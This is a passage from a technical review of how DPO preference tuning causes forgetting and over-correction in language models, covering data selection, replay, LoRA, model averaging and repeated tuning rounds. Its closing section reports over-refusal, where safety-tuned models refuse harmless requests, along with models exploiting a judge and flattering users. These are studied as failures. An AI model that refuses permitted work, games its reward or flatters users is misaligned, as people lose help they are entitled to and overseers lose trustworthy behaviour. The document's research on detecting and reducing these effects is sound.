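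The main experiment compared ways of selecting 5% of the 43,835 helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, a public data set of human preferences. Each cell gives forgetting, then gain, in percentage points:

| Pairs used | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 |
| Easiest to learn (Selective DPO) | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 |
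| Most agreement among reward models (PD) | 4.19 / 4.61 | 1.45 / 3.46 |
| Lowest risk (BALIGN) | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 |

On Llama, BALIGN and PD happen to have the same gain, so their forgetting is directly comparable, and BALIGN's is about a fifth of PD's. The Selective DPO run took about 51 steps, against roughly 1,030 for the full data, but caused almost as much forgetting, so a shorter run doesn't necessarily cause much less forgetting.

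Part of BALIGN's advantage over the full data comes from training less. Training on a random 5% of the data cut Llama's forgetting by 61% and its gain by only 16%, much as early stopping might. BALIGN's advantage over random pairs on the five benchmarks is also weaker than its 1.23-point average lead suggests, because 1.10 of those points come from the coding test, where the difference was nine problems out of 164. The random pairs did better on IFEval. BALIGN's advantage over them is clearer in the gain. When Llama was trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs instead, random selection and BALIGN caused similar forgetting (1.08 and 0.93 points), but the gains were 7.00 and 10.82 respectively.

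Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, ten times Zephyr's, and report no search over learning rates. Training on the full data might have caused much less forgetting at a lower rate. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.5, and BALIGN kept its lead over the other methods. They also tuned BALIGN's weights separately for each model. The gain measures only how well the model ranks existing answers, which poorly predicts the quality of the answers it writes itself, so the results don't establish that people would prefer the BALIGN models in conversation.

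### When filtering only weakens the training

Filtering can also have no more effect than lowering the learning rate. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 articles through continued pretraining, then used preference tuning to help it recall them. The preferred answers came from the question set and the rejected ones from the model. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones mainly in style, so DPO suppressed knowledge the model had just acquired.

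Before preference tuning, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly. After DPO on all the pairs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, it answered 47.0% correctly. Two changes each prevented this drop without improving the model. The first was a strict filter that removed pairs whose rejected answer was factually correct. It kept only 12% of the pairs, and training on them gave an accuracy of 56.0%. The second was to train on all the pairs at a quarter of the learning rate, which gave 56.3%.

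What did help was to use the style-only pairs in reverse. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a real factual difference, style-debiased DPO swaps the labels of the rest and gives them the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is one third, two reversed pairs at half weight cancel the preference for style in one ordinary pair and leave the factual difference. Accuracy rose to 59.2% at the best checkpoint, and the best checkpoints of three runs with different random seeds averaged 58.6%. Ordinary DPO reached at most 56.8% across three learning rates, with and without filters, so a poorly chosen DPO rate is unlikely to explain the difference. A poorly chosen rate could explain the differences from IPO and two other alternatives, which the team ran at only one rate.

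### Replay of general examples

Replay mixes examples of older or more general tasks into the new data. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

where the number of general examples sets their influence. In contrast to the reference model, which affects DPO only through the answers in the new pairs, replay gives the loss a direct measurement of behaviour elsewhere. It protects that behaviour only as far as the replayed examples represent it.

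Yamamoto and Kawahara used general pairs for roughly half of their preference data and trained on those pairs with ordinary DPO. The average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths fell by only 0.8 percentage points in the preference stage. Scores fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and rose by 1.0 on a science test. Most of the decline came before DPO, as continued pretraining had already lowered the average by 6.3 points.

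We can't tell from this small change how much replay helped, because every loss in the comparison used it. The general data were 43,835 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. Llama lost 5.35 points when trained on apparently the same set in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though with ten times the learning rate and for three epochs. Replaying public data in place of a model's original training data also trains the model on new material.

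Forgetting also appears to have depended on how much preference tuning changed the model. At the end of full runs on unfiltered data, the benchmark average was usually 1.4 to 1.6 points below its level before tuning. DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the average by only 0.2 points, but it also barely changed accuracy on the articles. Even with replay, gains in these runs came with benchmark losses.

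The benchmark average hardly changed, so it also did not reflect a large change in the style of the answers. Style-debiased DPO lengthened the average answer from 28 words to 200 at its best checkpoint, and by the end of the run 14% of answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. This is a considerable side effect for training meant only to nudge the model.

*MetaGDPO* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) chooses its replay examples by testing several small models. It keeps a few questions on skills these models have largely mastered, to help preserve those skills, alongside harder ones. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average over a broad set of benchmarks from 79.0 to 80.9, whereas training on a small set of difficult maths problems lowered it to 70.2. The method also changed the loss, so the result again doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The *CapTrack* team did test removing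 its general examples, with mixed results. To measure replay's contribution, a developer would have to run the same tuning with and without it, adjusting the learning rate until both runs had the same gain on the target.

### LoRA as a constraint

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices and $s$ is a fixed multiplier. At rank 16, the update to a layer with 4,096 inputs depends on at most 16 independent directions in the input. If an input has no component along any of them, the layer gives the same output as before. The constraint may still do little to preserve the model's earlier behaviour, because the learned directions can be present in nearly every conversation.

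In the *CapTrack* trials, which used SFT, a lower LoRA rank reduced both the gain and the forgetting, much like a lower learning rate. Testing whether LoRA causes less forgetting than cautious full training would require runs matched for gain, and the answer could differ for DPO.

A developer can shrink an adapter's scaling factor $s$ after training, and halving it gives exactly the same weights as averaging the tuned and original models equally.

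### Averaging with the starting model

Weight averaging leaves the training run alone and moves the finished model part of the way back. At a weight of 0.5, a parameter that went from 0.0200 to 0.0204 becomes 0.0202. For small changes, log-probabilities also move roughly halfway. The table applies this to the Canberra example, with invented figures for a tuned model that has stopped flattering the user but now gets a sum wrong:

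| Log-probability in nats | Original | Average | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction about Canberra | −42 | −41 | −40 |
| Flattering answer | −35 | −39.5 | −44 |
| Lead of the correction | −7 | −1.5 | +4 |
| Lead of the right sum over a wrong one | +3 | +1 | −1 |

The average gets the sum right, as before tuning, but the flattering answer is again about 4.5 times as probable as the correction. With a weight of 0.7 on the tuned model, the merged model would favour the right answer in both cases, by 0.7 nats for the correction and 0.2 for the sum. Averaging can keep a wanted change and remove an unwanted one if tuning has moved the wanted change further past the point where the favoured answer switches. In a real model, some prompts will be on each side of that point.

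For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the starting model, so a model halfway between the starting and tuned models has about a quarter of the tuned model's divergence. If the tuned model was at the peak of the curve that Rafailov and colleagues fitted, the curve implies that the halfway model keeps about 85% of the gain. However, they fitted the curve to training runs, not to averaged models. A run with a lower learning rate could also reach a similar point.

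Most of the tests so far are on SFT. Kim and colleagues list merging as one of the methods that have substantially improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting in SFT. In *CapTrack*, however, merging reduced the legal gain, even with a DPO model.

Averaging is at least easy to try, because the developer can test mixing weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on both the target and the old skills after a single training run. The calculation needs 32-bit parameters. For a parameter near 0.02, a shift of 1 × 10⁻⁴ survives rounding to bfloat16 but a shift of 5 × 10⁻⁵ does not, so an average rounded to 16 bits could lose more of the tuning than the mixing weight implies.

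## Repeated tuning: what later rounds do to earlier behaviour

Many models go through preference tuning more than once. Meta ran six rounds on Llama 3, and an outsider who adapts a released model adds another round to the developer's. A behaviour learned in one round can later weaken because a new goal conflicts with it, because small unintended changes build up, or because the developer trains too long on a single goal. In the most detailed experiment so far, most of the losses seem to come from conflict between goals. There is less evidence that repeated tuning itself causes lasting damage.

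### How changes add up when the reference is reset

At the start of a new round, developers usually take the current model as the new reference. Every margin then returns to zero, and β permits the same amount of change again. Using the earlier formula for the best model, with $r_n$ and $\beta_n$ as the reward and β in round $n$, the result of that round is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_n(x)}\,\pi_{n-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_n(x,y)}{\beta_n}\Big)$$

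Substituting each round into the next gives the model after $N$ rounds:

$$\pi_N(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{r_n(x,y)}{\beta_n}\Big)$$

If every round uses the same reward and the same β, the exponent after $N$ rounds is $Nr/\beta$, the same as for a single round with β divided by $N$. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.02. For a preference that holds 90% of the time, each of these rounds adds 22 nats to the margin, for a total of 110. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive a more general two-round formula in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, which reduces to this one if the second round includes no extra reward for the first goal.

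The result holds only if each round trains until it fits its reward completely, the reward is finite, and the model can represent any distribution over answers. Real runs rarely meet these conditions, so the learning rate and number of steps usually limit each round more than β does. Changes can still accumulate because each new round allows the weights to move further.

The rewards in the formula also add up when the rounds have different goals, so the order of the rounds should not matter. A later round should weaken an earlier preference only if its own reward opposes that preference.

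Keeping the original model as the reference throughout would prevent this build-up, because a second round on the same goal would start with every margin already at its target and change nothing. But if the second round has a different goal, a fixed reference can erase the first round. Suppose round one gave the correction about Canberra a margin of 22 nats, and round two concerns tone, on which people find the two answers equally good. The target margin for round two is then zero. Training toward that target keeps the 22 nats if the margin is measured from the round-one model, but removes them if it is measured from the original model. Resetting the reference therefore protects earlier goals better but limits total change less tightly.

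A developer who resets the reference model also needs to measure the distance from the original model. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so ten rounds of 0.01 nats each can add up to about 1 nat if they all move the model in the same direction, but only about 0.1 nats if their directions are unrelated.

### Two goals, trained in both orders

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* tests what happens to one preference when a second round targets another. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA at rank 32, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.3, for one epoch per round. Each round used the model it started from as the reference, but the team always measured margins against the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

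They used four data sets with two goals each and trained on the goals in both orders. HH-RLHF has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two goals, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. They took verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback.

The table shows how well the model kept the first goal. Margins are in the paper's units, which are nats multiplied by β, so 0.3 is one nat. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, and 50% means no change from the original model. The "sum" column is the prediction from the theory above, which is the margin after round one plus the effect that the later goal had on the same pairs when the team trained on that goal first.

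| Earlier goal, then later goal | Margin after round 1 | Margin after round 2 | Sum | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 3.69 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
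| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | 15.39 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 14.35 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.33 | 13.11 | 12.80 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

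On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed 23.6% of the harmlessness margin. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 when applied to the original model and by 0.503 when applied after a round of helpfulness training, so its effect was about the same whether or not the model had just been trained to be helpful. The two training orders also produced similar final margins, at 0.28 and 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.71 and 0.61 for harmlessness. These results suggest that the larger percentage loss in helpfulness is not evidence that helpfulness is more fragile or that the order of training is crucial.

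In most of the other runs, the sum is also close to the measured margin. The main exception is coherence, which fell by 0.2 after verbosity training even though the same training had hardly affected it in the original model. Drift could explain that loss, as could an interaction between the two goals that a sum doesn't capture. The results look much more like two sets of effects adding up than a second round erasing the first. Before a new round, a developer can run the same test by tuning a copy of the original model on the new goal alone and checking whether performance on the old goal falls.

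The goals conflicted because training on one set of prompts changed how the model ranked answers to prompts in the other set. Contradictory labels were not the cause. The team found no pair in HH-RLHF that had opposite labels in the two sets, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped.

### When both goals improve

On UltraFeedback, training on either instruction following or honesty also improved the other, which the team calls positive transfer. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.47, higher than the 5.33 from honesty training. The preference pairs for the two goals probably favour much the same answers, so the two rounds are close to two rounds on one goal, where β is halved under the theory.

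The results fit that description. In the second round, the instruction-following margin rose from 8.2 to 15.1, or from 27 to 50 nats, but accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 87.8%. Most of the extra margin therefore went to pairs that the model had already learned. This was possible because resetting the reference returned each pair's margin to zero and restored its full weight in the gradient. If margins had still been measured from the original model, a pair with a margin of 8.2 would have had less than 0.1% of its starting weight.

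The average margin can also rise while many pairs get worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin, but helpfulness accuracy fell by almost ten points. The margins on some pairs must have grown a great deal while those on many others fell below zero.

For each pair, the team measured the preferred answer's lead, meaning how much more log-probability per token the model gave it than the other answer, before and after the second round. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the lead had grown in only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. The team also sorted the pairs into quarters by their lead after round one. The quarter with the smallest leads did not change on average, while the quarter with the largest lost 0.093 nats per token, so a strong preference after round one is not guaranteed to survive round two. On UltraFeedback, the lead grew in about 80%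 of pairs, and the quarter with the largest leads gained most, at 0.8 to 1.0 nats per token.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. After coherence training, the total margin for verbosity fell, but the per-token margin improved in 60.9% of the verbosity pairs. The preferred answers in the verbosity pairs are longer, so correcting for length makes a large difference.

All these figures come from scoring existing answers, which is a poor guide to what a model will write. The team ran each order once, with a single random seed, and used five times the learning rate that TRL's documentation recommends for adapters. A second round at a lower learning rate might have preserved more of the earlier behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test this.

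### What the gradients and adapters can tell us

The team also tested whether the second round directly undid the first. They compared the gradients for the current and earlier goals on a fixed batch at intervals during round two. The cosine between two gradients is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In all eight runs it averaged between −0.007 and +0.028. The team takes this as evidence against direct opposition and suggests indirect causes, such as drift or one goal having a stronger training signal.

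The problem with this interpretation is that the test failed to detect strong agreement on UltraFeedback, so it could just as easily miss strong conflict. Training on either goal strongly improved the other, so the gradients should have pointed in similar directions if the test could detect such a relationship. Instead, the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001.

Noise may be the reason, since the gradient from a small batch reflects the particular examples in it as well as the goal. If the goal accounts for a tenth of each gradient's length and the rest is unrelated noise, two directly opposed goals give a cosine of only −0.01. Comparing two batches for the same goal would show how high the cosine can get, but the paper does not include that control.

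The evidence from the adapters is weaker still. The team flattened the LoRA matrices into one vector and compared the round-one adapter with the change made in round two. The change was 4.5% to 16.1% as long as the round-one adapter and almost exactly at right angles to it. They concluded that later training moves the adapter sideways and does not reverse the earlier change.

However, the length of the round-one adapter was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, although the number of steps ranged from 58 to 875. LoRA's random starting values probably explain this. With the usual initialisation, $B$ adds nothing to the length at first, and each random matrix $A$ of rank 32 contributes 32/3 to the squared length, whatever its number of inputs. The team adapted seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, so the expected length before any training is

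$$\sqrt{7 \times 32 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

The vector therefore consists almost entirely of random numbers from before training. Any later update would be nearly at right angles to it, whether the goals agreed or conflicted. The percentages are also misleading, because they compare round two's change with the random start rather than with what the model learned in round one.

The size of the round-two change mainly reflects how long the round lasted. It was about 5% for 58 to 69 steps, 9% for about 281 and 16% for 875, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A better test would subtract the starting values and compare the changes made in the two rounds, ideally using the product $BA$, which is what alters the model's weights. The team treats the adapter analysis only as supporting evidence.

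### Whether a high β leaves lasting damage

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) asks whether a model recovers from a badly chosen setting when training continues at a better one. For the main part of the study, Pollanen trained three base models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B) at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used LoRA and lasted 200 steps, with batches of four pairs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pollanen then tested each model on 14 short items, only three of which tested logic, and scored it by subtracting the log-probability per token of the wrong answer from that of the right one.

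On Mistral, the average logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at every other value tested, including 0.009. The difference between the scores at 0.008 (+0.16) and 0.009 (−0.06) could easily be chance, because each came from a single run and the standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13. Pollanen compares the sign changes to a phase transition, a sudden change in state, but also warns that runs near the edges of this range can change sign with the seed.

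For Llama 2, the final preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs, so runs with larger margins tended to have worse logic scores. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. A strong correlation does not measure the size of an effect, and Pollanen describes Llama's logic scores as nearly flat. The result still supports Rafailov and colleagues' earlier finding that the training margin is a poor way to choose a model.

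The paper also warns against relying on one score, although its evidence that GSM8K concealed a loss of reasoning ability is weak. Mistral did best on GSM8K at β = 0.02, where the text calls its logic score strongly negative, but the table gives that score as −0.02, which is practically zero.

To test for lasting damage, Pollanen trained Mistral either for 200 steps at β = 0.01 or for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01, with five seeds for each schedule.

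| Test items | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All five seeds had worse logic scores after the longer path. Pollanen concludes that training at a high β causes losses that persist after β is reduced, and compares this to metal that hardens when bent. But the longer path also had twice as many training steps. Without a 400-step run at β = 0.01, we can't tell whether the higher β or the extra training caused the losses.

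The theory gives another reason to suspect the amount of training. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure, but with Adam it mainly restrains change later in a run. If the second phase used a new reference model, the two phases together would allow as much change as a single round at β ≈ 0.0067, since 1/0.02 + 1/0.01 = 150. The longer path would then be less constrained overall, despite its stricter first phase.

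These were also base models, and the sweep used a learning rate a hundred times Zephyr's. The experiment is a good reason to check a model's abilities after every phase, but it does not establish that a high β permanently damages a model.

### Several rounds on one goal with the model's own answers

Developers often repeat DPO on a single goal deliberately, and several rounds can bring large gains in the behaviour they target. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, a judge or an answer key ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs, which keeps the data on-policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model is also the judge. After three rounds, a Llama 2 70B model was better at both following instructions and judging answers, and it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

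A model that supplies its own reward can also reinforce its own mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, and each round resets the reference to that model. If a round fits this reward perfectly, the formula for the best model becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

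When the reward is the model's own log-probability and β = 1, each round squares the odds of one answer over another. A model that gives one of two answers a probability of 60% would give it 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not that answer was right. The log-odds double in each round, whereas with a fixed outside reward they grow by the same amount each time. Yuan and colleagues instead prompt the model to assess each answer, so the odds need not grow this way in their method.

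According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that does not improve along with the model over several rounds eventually stops giving useful feedback, and the model learns to exploit it. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore trains the model's judgements as well as its answers and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

An answer key avoids these problems because the reward stays fixed and accurate. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with questions on general knowledge, maths and coding. They first ran SFT on each task. In every later round, they sampled 50 answers per question from the model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO. They also tried repeated SFT on correct answers, and alternating SFT and DPO.

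Accuracy rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral's best GSM8K score was 71.0% with repeated DPO and 72.8% with alternating rounds, up from 61.8% after the initial SFT. Gains were much smaller on harder tasks. With DPO, Llama 3's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose only from 15.3% to 15.7%. A method that included DPO did best when more than half of the model's sampled answers were already correct, and repeated SFT usually did best otherwise. This pattern held in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

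To examine what Mistral had gained, Wu and colleagues then took the questions that the SFT model had got wrong and a later model got right, and let the SFT model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly made the model better at choosing an answer it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses will usually include the right answer, but the result also held for maths and code.

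But the rounds also made the answers less varied. Among both correct and incorrect answers, the model used fewer distinct phrases and equations, and its answers became more similar in meaning. *DIVE* (2025) likewise describes a loss of variety that accumulates from round to round.

The theory does not predict all of this loss. If the reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any incorrect one, the best model raises the probability of all correct answers to a question by the same factor, however many rounds there are. Incorrect answers should become rarer, but the correct ones should stay as varied as before. Instead, the correct answers became less varied, which suggests an effect of the training process itself. Squeezing, in which the most probable answers gain most, is a likely candidate. This loss of variety is a useful sign of drift because the reward does not favour it. *DIVE* proposes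 to counter it by sampling more candidate answers and choosing varied pairs from all earlier rounds, although answers from earlier models are less on-policy.

To see how the gains carried over to other problems, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with repeated SFT and with alternating rounds, but rose with repeated DPO. They still argue that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But they measure this gap as a share of the accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even if both levels improve, and a wider gap alone does not show that the model got worse at hard problems. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap would grow from 75%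 to 78%.

### Methods that protect earlier rounds

Lou and colleagues change the DPO loss so that a second round takes account of the first. Let $m_1$ be the margin that the first round gave a pair, and $m_2$ the margin it has gained since. The loss for a pair in round two is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m_2 - \alpha\beta m_1\big)$$

A pair gets more weight if the first round favoured the same answer as the new label, which makes $m_1$ positive, and less if it favoured the other answer. With the team's settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a first-round margin of 30 nats against the new label reduces the pair's initial weight by only 15%, but a margin of 300 nats reduces it by about 90%. The method therefore mainly protects preferences for which the first round produced large margins. It needs little extra computing because the program can save and reuse the first-round probabilities.

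The test models were SFT versions of Llama 2. In one experiment, Lou and colleagues trained the 7B model first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, with pairs altered so that the preferred harmless answer was sometimes a bare refusal. They then asked it 200 harmless questions. After one epoch of ordinary DPO on harmlessness, the model refused 62.5% of them, and after five epochs it still refused 46.0%. With the modified loss, it refused none at any stage.

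In this case, the two rounds had conflicting goals, and training also went on too long. In the theory, a second round adds its reward to the first and should leave the helpfulness reward intact. But if each pair is labelled only once, the second reward has no upper limit, so with enough training it can outweigh anything the model learned in the first round.

Protecting helpfulness reduced harmlessness. When GPT-4 compared the two 7B models, it chose the one trained with the modified loss on about 80% of the helpfulness questions but only about 41% of the harmlessness ones. Raising α preserved more helpfulness and reduced harmlessness further. Both losses were tested at the same learning rate, so we can't tell whether a second round of ordinary DPO at a lower learning rate would have produced a similar tradeoff.

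Another experiment comes closer to isolating drift. It had four rounds of tuning, each of which rewarded answers containing a different special marker. Markers from the other rounds appeared in 10% of answers, equally often in preferred and rejected ones, so the labels did not discourage them. After four rounds of ordinary DPO, 99.7% of the model's answers contained the fourth marker, but only 10.7% contained the first, 1.3% the second and none the third. With the modified loss, the shares were 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3%, in the same order. Ordinary DPO can therefore remove an earlier behaviour that the new labels do not discourage, unless the markers displaced one another because they belonged in the same place in the answer. On four real qualities from HelpSteer2, the modified loss had a much smaller advantage, with win rates between 49% and 58%.

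Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine several protections. They mix stored pairs from earlier tasks into each new one and reduce the weight of pairs the model has already learned. After each task, they discard the weakest components of the LoRA update and halve the part that lies along earlier updates. Their loss is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)^2\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Ordinary DPO already reduces the weight of learned pairs, although the paper presents the extra factor as a remedy for DPO's equal treatment of every pair. The new loss reduces that weight much faster. When $\sigma(\beta m)$ reaches 0.9, a pair keeps 20% of its starting weight under DPO and about 1% under the new loss.

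Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on six tasks in a row, including general chat, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The retention score below is the average change in performance on the first five tasks, measured from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence. A DeepSeek model graded the answers.

| Method | Retention | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
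| Penalty on changing important weights | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay of earlier pairs | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Trained prompts | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Separate model for each task | – | 54.8 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 |

The method that trains only a set of prompts had the best retention score but the worst final average. It had little to forget because it learned little, so a retention score is hard to interpret without a measure of what the model learned. LifeAlign did well on both retention and final average. Most of its advantage came from how it processes the updates, a step that alone brought the retention score from −7.0 to about zero. The new loss alone brought it to −4.5. LifeAlign's advantage over replay in the final average was smaller on other models, at 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Mistral 7B.

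These figures can't show how much forgetting DPO causes by itself. On every task, Li and colleagues ran three epochs of SFT before DPO, using an SFT learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the DPO rate. SFT at that rate could account for much of the forgetting, and the experiment did not include a sequence of DPO rounds without SFT.

A developer who still has the old preference pairs can train on all the goals together, which is simpler and came within half a point of LifeAlign (last row of the table). Joint training may work less well when goals conflict. Lou and colleagues' 7B model beat one trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in 78% to 87% of helpfulness comparisons, though their mixture gave harmlessness priority whenever the two conflicted. Outsiders can rarely use joint training because they usually lack the earlier pairs. Lou and colleagues' loss doesn't need those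 pairs, but it does need the model from before the earlier round, which developers do not always release.

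## Over-correction in behaviour tests and released systems

Even a single round of preference tuning can overshoot its target. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests have started refusing harmless ones, and models trained on human preferences have written much longer answers than the ones people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users. In most of these cases the training signal favoured the unwanted behaviour, so a lower learning rate would have reduced the overshoot mainly by reducing the intended change too. The clearest exception is a large Llama model that began refusing harmless requests after making most of its safety gains.

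### Harmless requests that look harmful

A typical safety pair contains a dangerous request, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. If every pair looks like this, a refusal is never the rejected answer. Tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 of them, 25 in each of ten types. One is about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program.

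The test also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The harmful prompts are too few and too simple to measure a model's safety in general.

With 250 prompts, a refusal rate near 10% has a sampling error of about four percentage points. OR-Bench, a later test, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, including a hard subset of about 1,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) adds another test set, MORBench, and uses similar prompts for training. In its experiments, DPO reduced refusals more when the training prompts were near the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses than when they were random OR-Bench prompts.

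The score also depends on how the tester recognises a refusal. Searching for stock phrases takes the least compute. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) searches the first 300 characters of each answer for ten such phrases, and the results agreed with a trained classifier on 97% to 99% of answers. A phrase search has no category for partial refusals. *DOG-DPO* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini judge the answers to XSTest and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

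### Varying the amount of safety data

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to make four released models more resistant to jailbreaks. Each training pair started from a prompt that had drawn an unsafe answer from the model. That answer was the rejected one, and the preferred one was a refusal written by Mistral 7B or Phi 3. After training, jailbreaks of types not used in training succeeded 10% to 30% less often. Three of the four models made most of this gain with the first 2,000 pairs.

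The team measured over-refusal on OR-Bench as the number of pairs grew. Llama 3.1 70B changed sharply after about 2,000 pairs and refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts by about 4,000. The other three models stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 pairs. When the team trained two of these three on larger sets, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the hard subset with 50,000 pairs, while Qwen 2.5 72B remained stable even with 100,000. The larger sets also included unlabelled requests from other collections, so they differed from the smaller sets in content as well as size.

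Llama 70B's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks hardly moved, but its answers to open-ended questions shared far fewer words with the expected ones, probably because it was refusing more. Multiple-choice benchmarks alone would not have revealed this problem. Qwen 72B didn't begin to over-refuse, but with 100,000 pairs its average on a set of general benchmarks dropped by about 10%.

Llama 70B and Qwen 72B were tuned with the same learning rate and batch size, so these settings can't explain why only one of them began to over-refuse, and something in their earlier training must matter. Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in the other direction, with models refusing less after DPO. They trained copies of a 1B model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them the same SFT and the same DPO on general preference data. Two of the copies performed almost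 identically after SFT, but DPO lowered the refusal rate on XSTest's harmful prompts by 52 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text and by 36 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with safety text. Tests of the starting model may therefore not predict how much a given set of preference pairs will change its behaviour.

The choice of preference pairs can make over-refusal much worse. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with standard ways of selecting pairs produced models that gave a safe answer every time but handled as few as 51.8% of the harmless prompts properly. A more careful selection did less damage, but the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered still fell from 91.8% before DPO to 80.7% after it. Safety rose by one percentage point on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests on which the model had already scored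 96%, and by eight points on WildChat, a set of real conversations.

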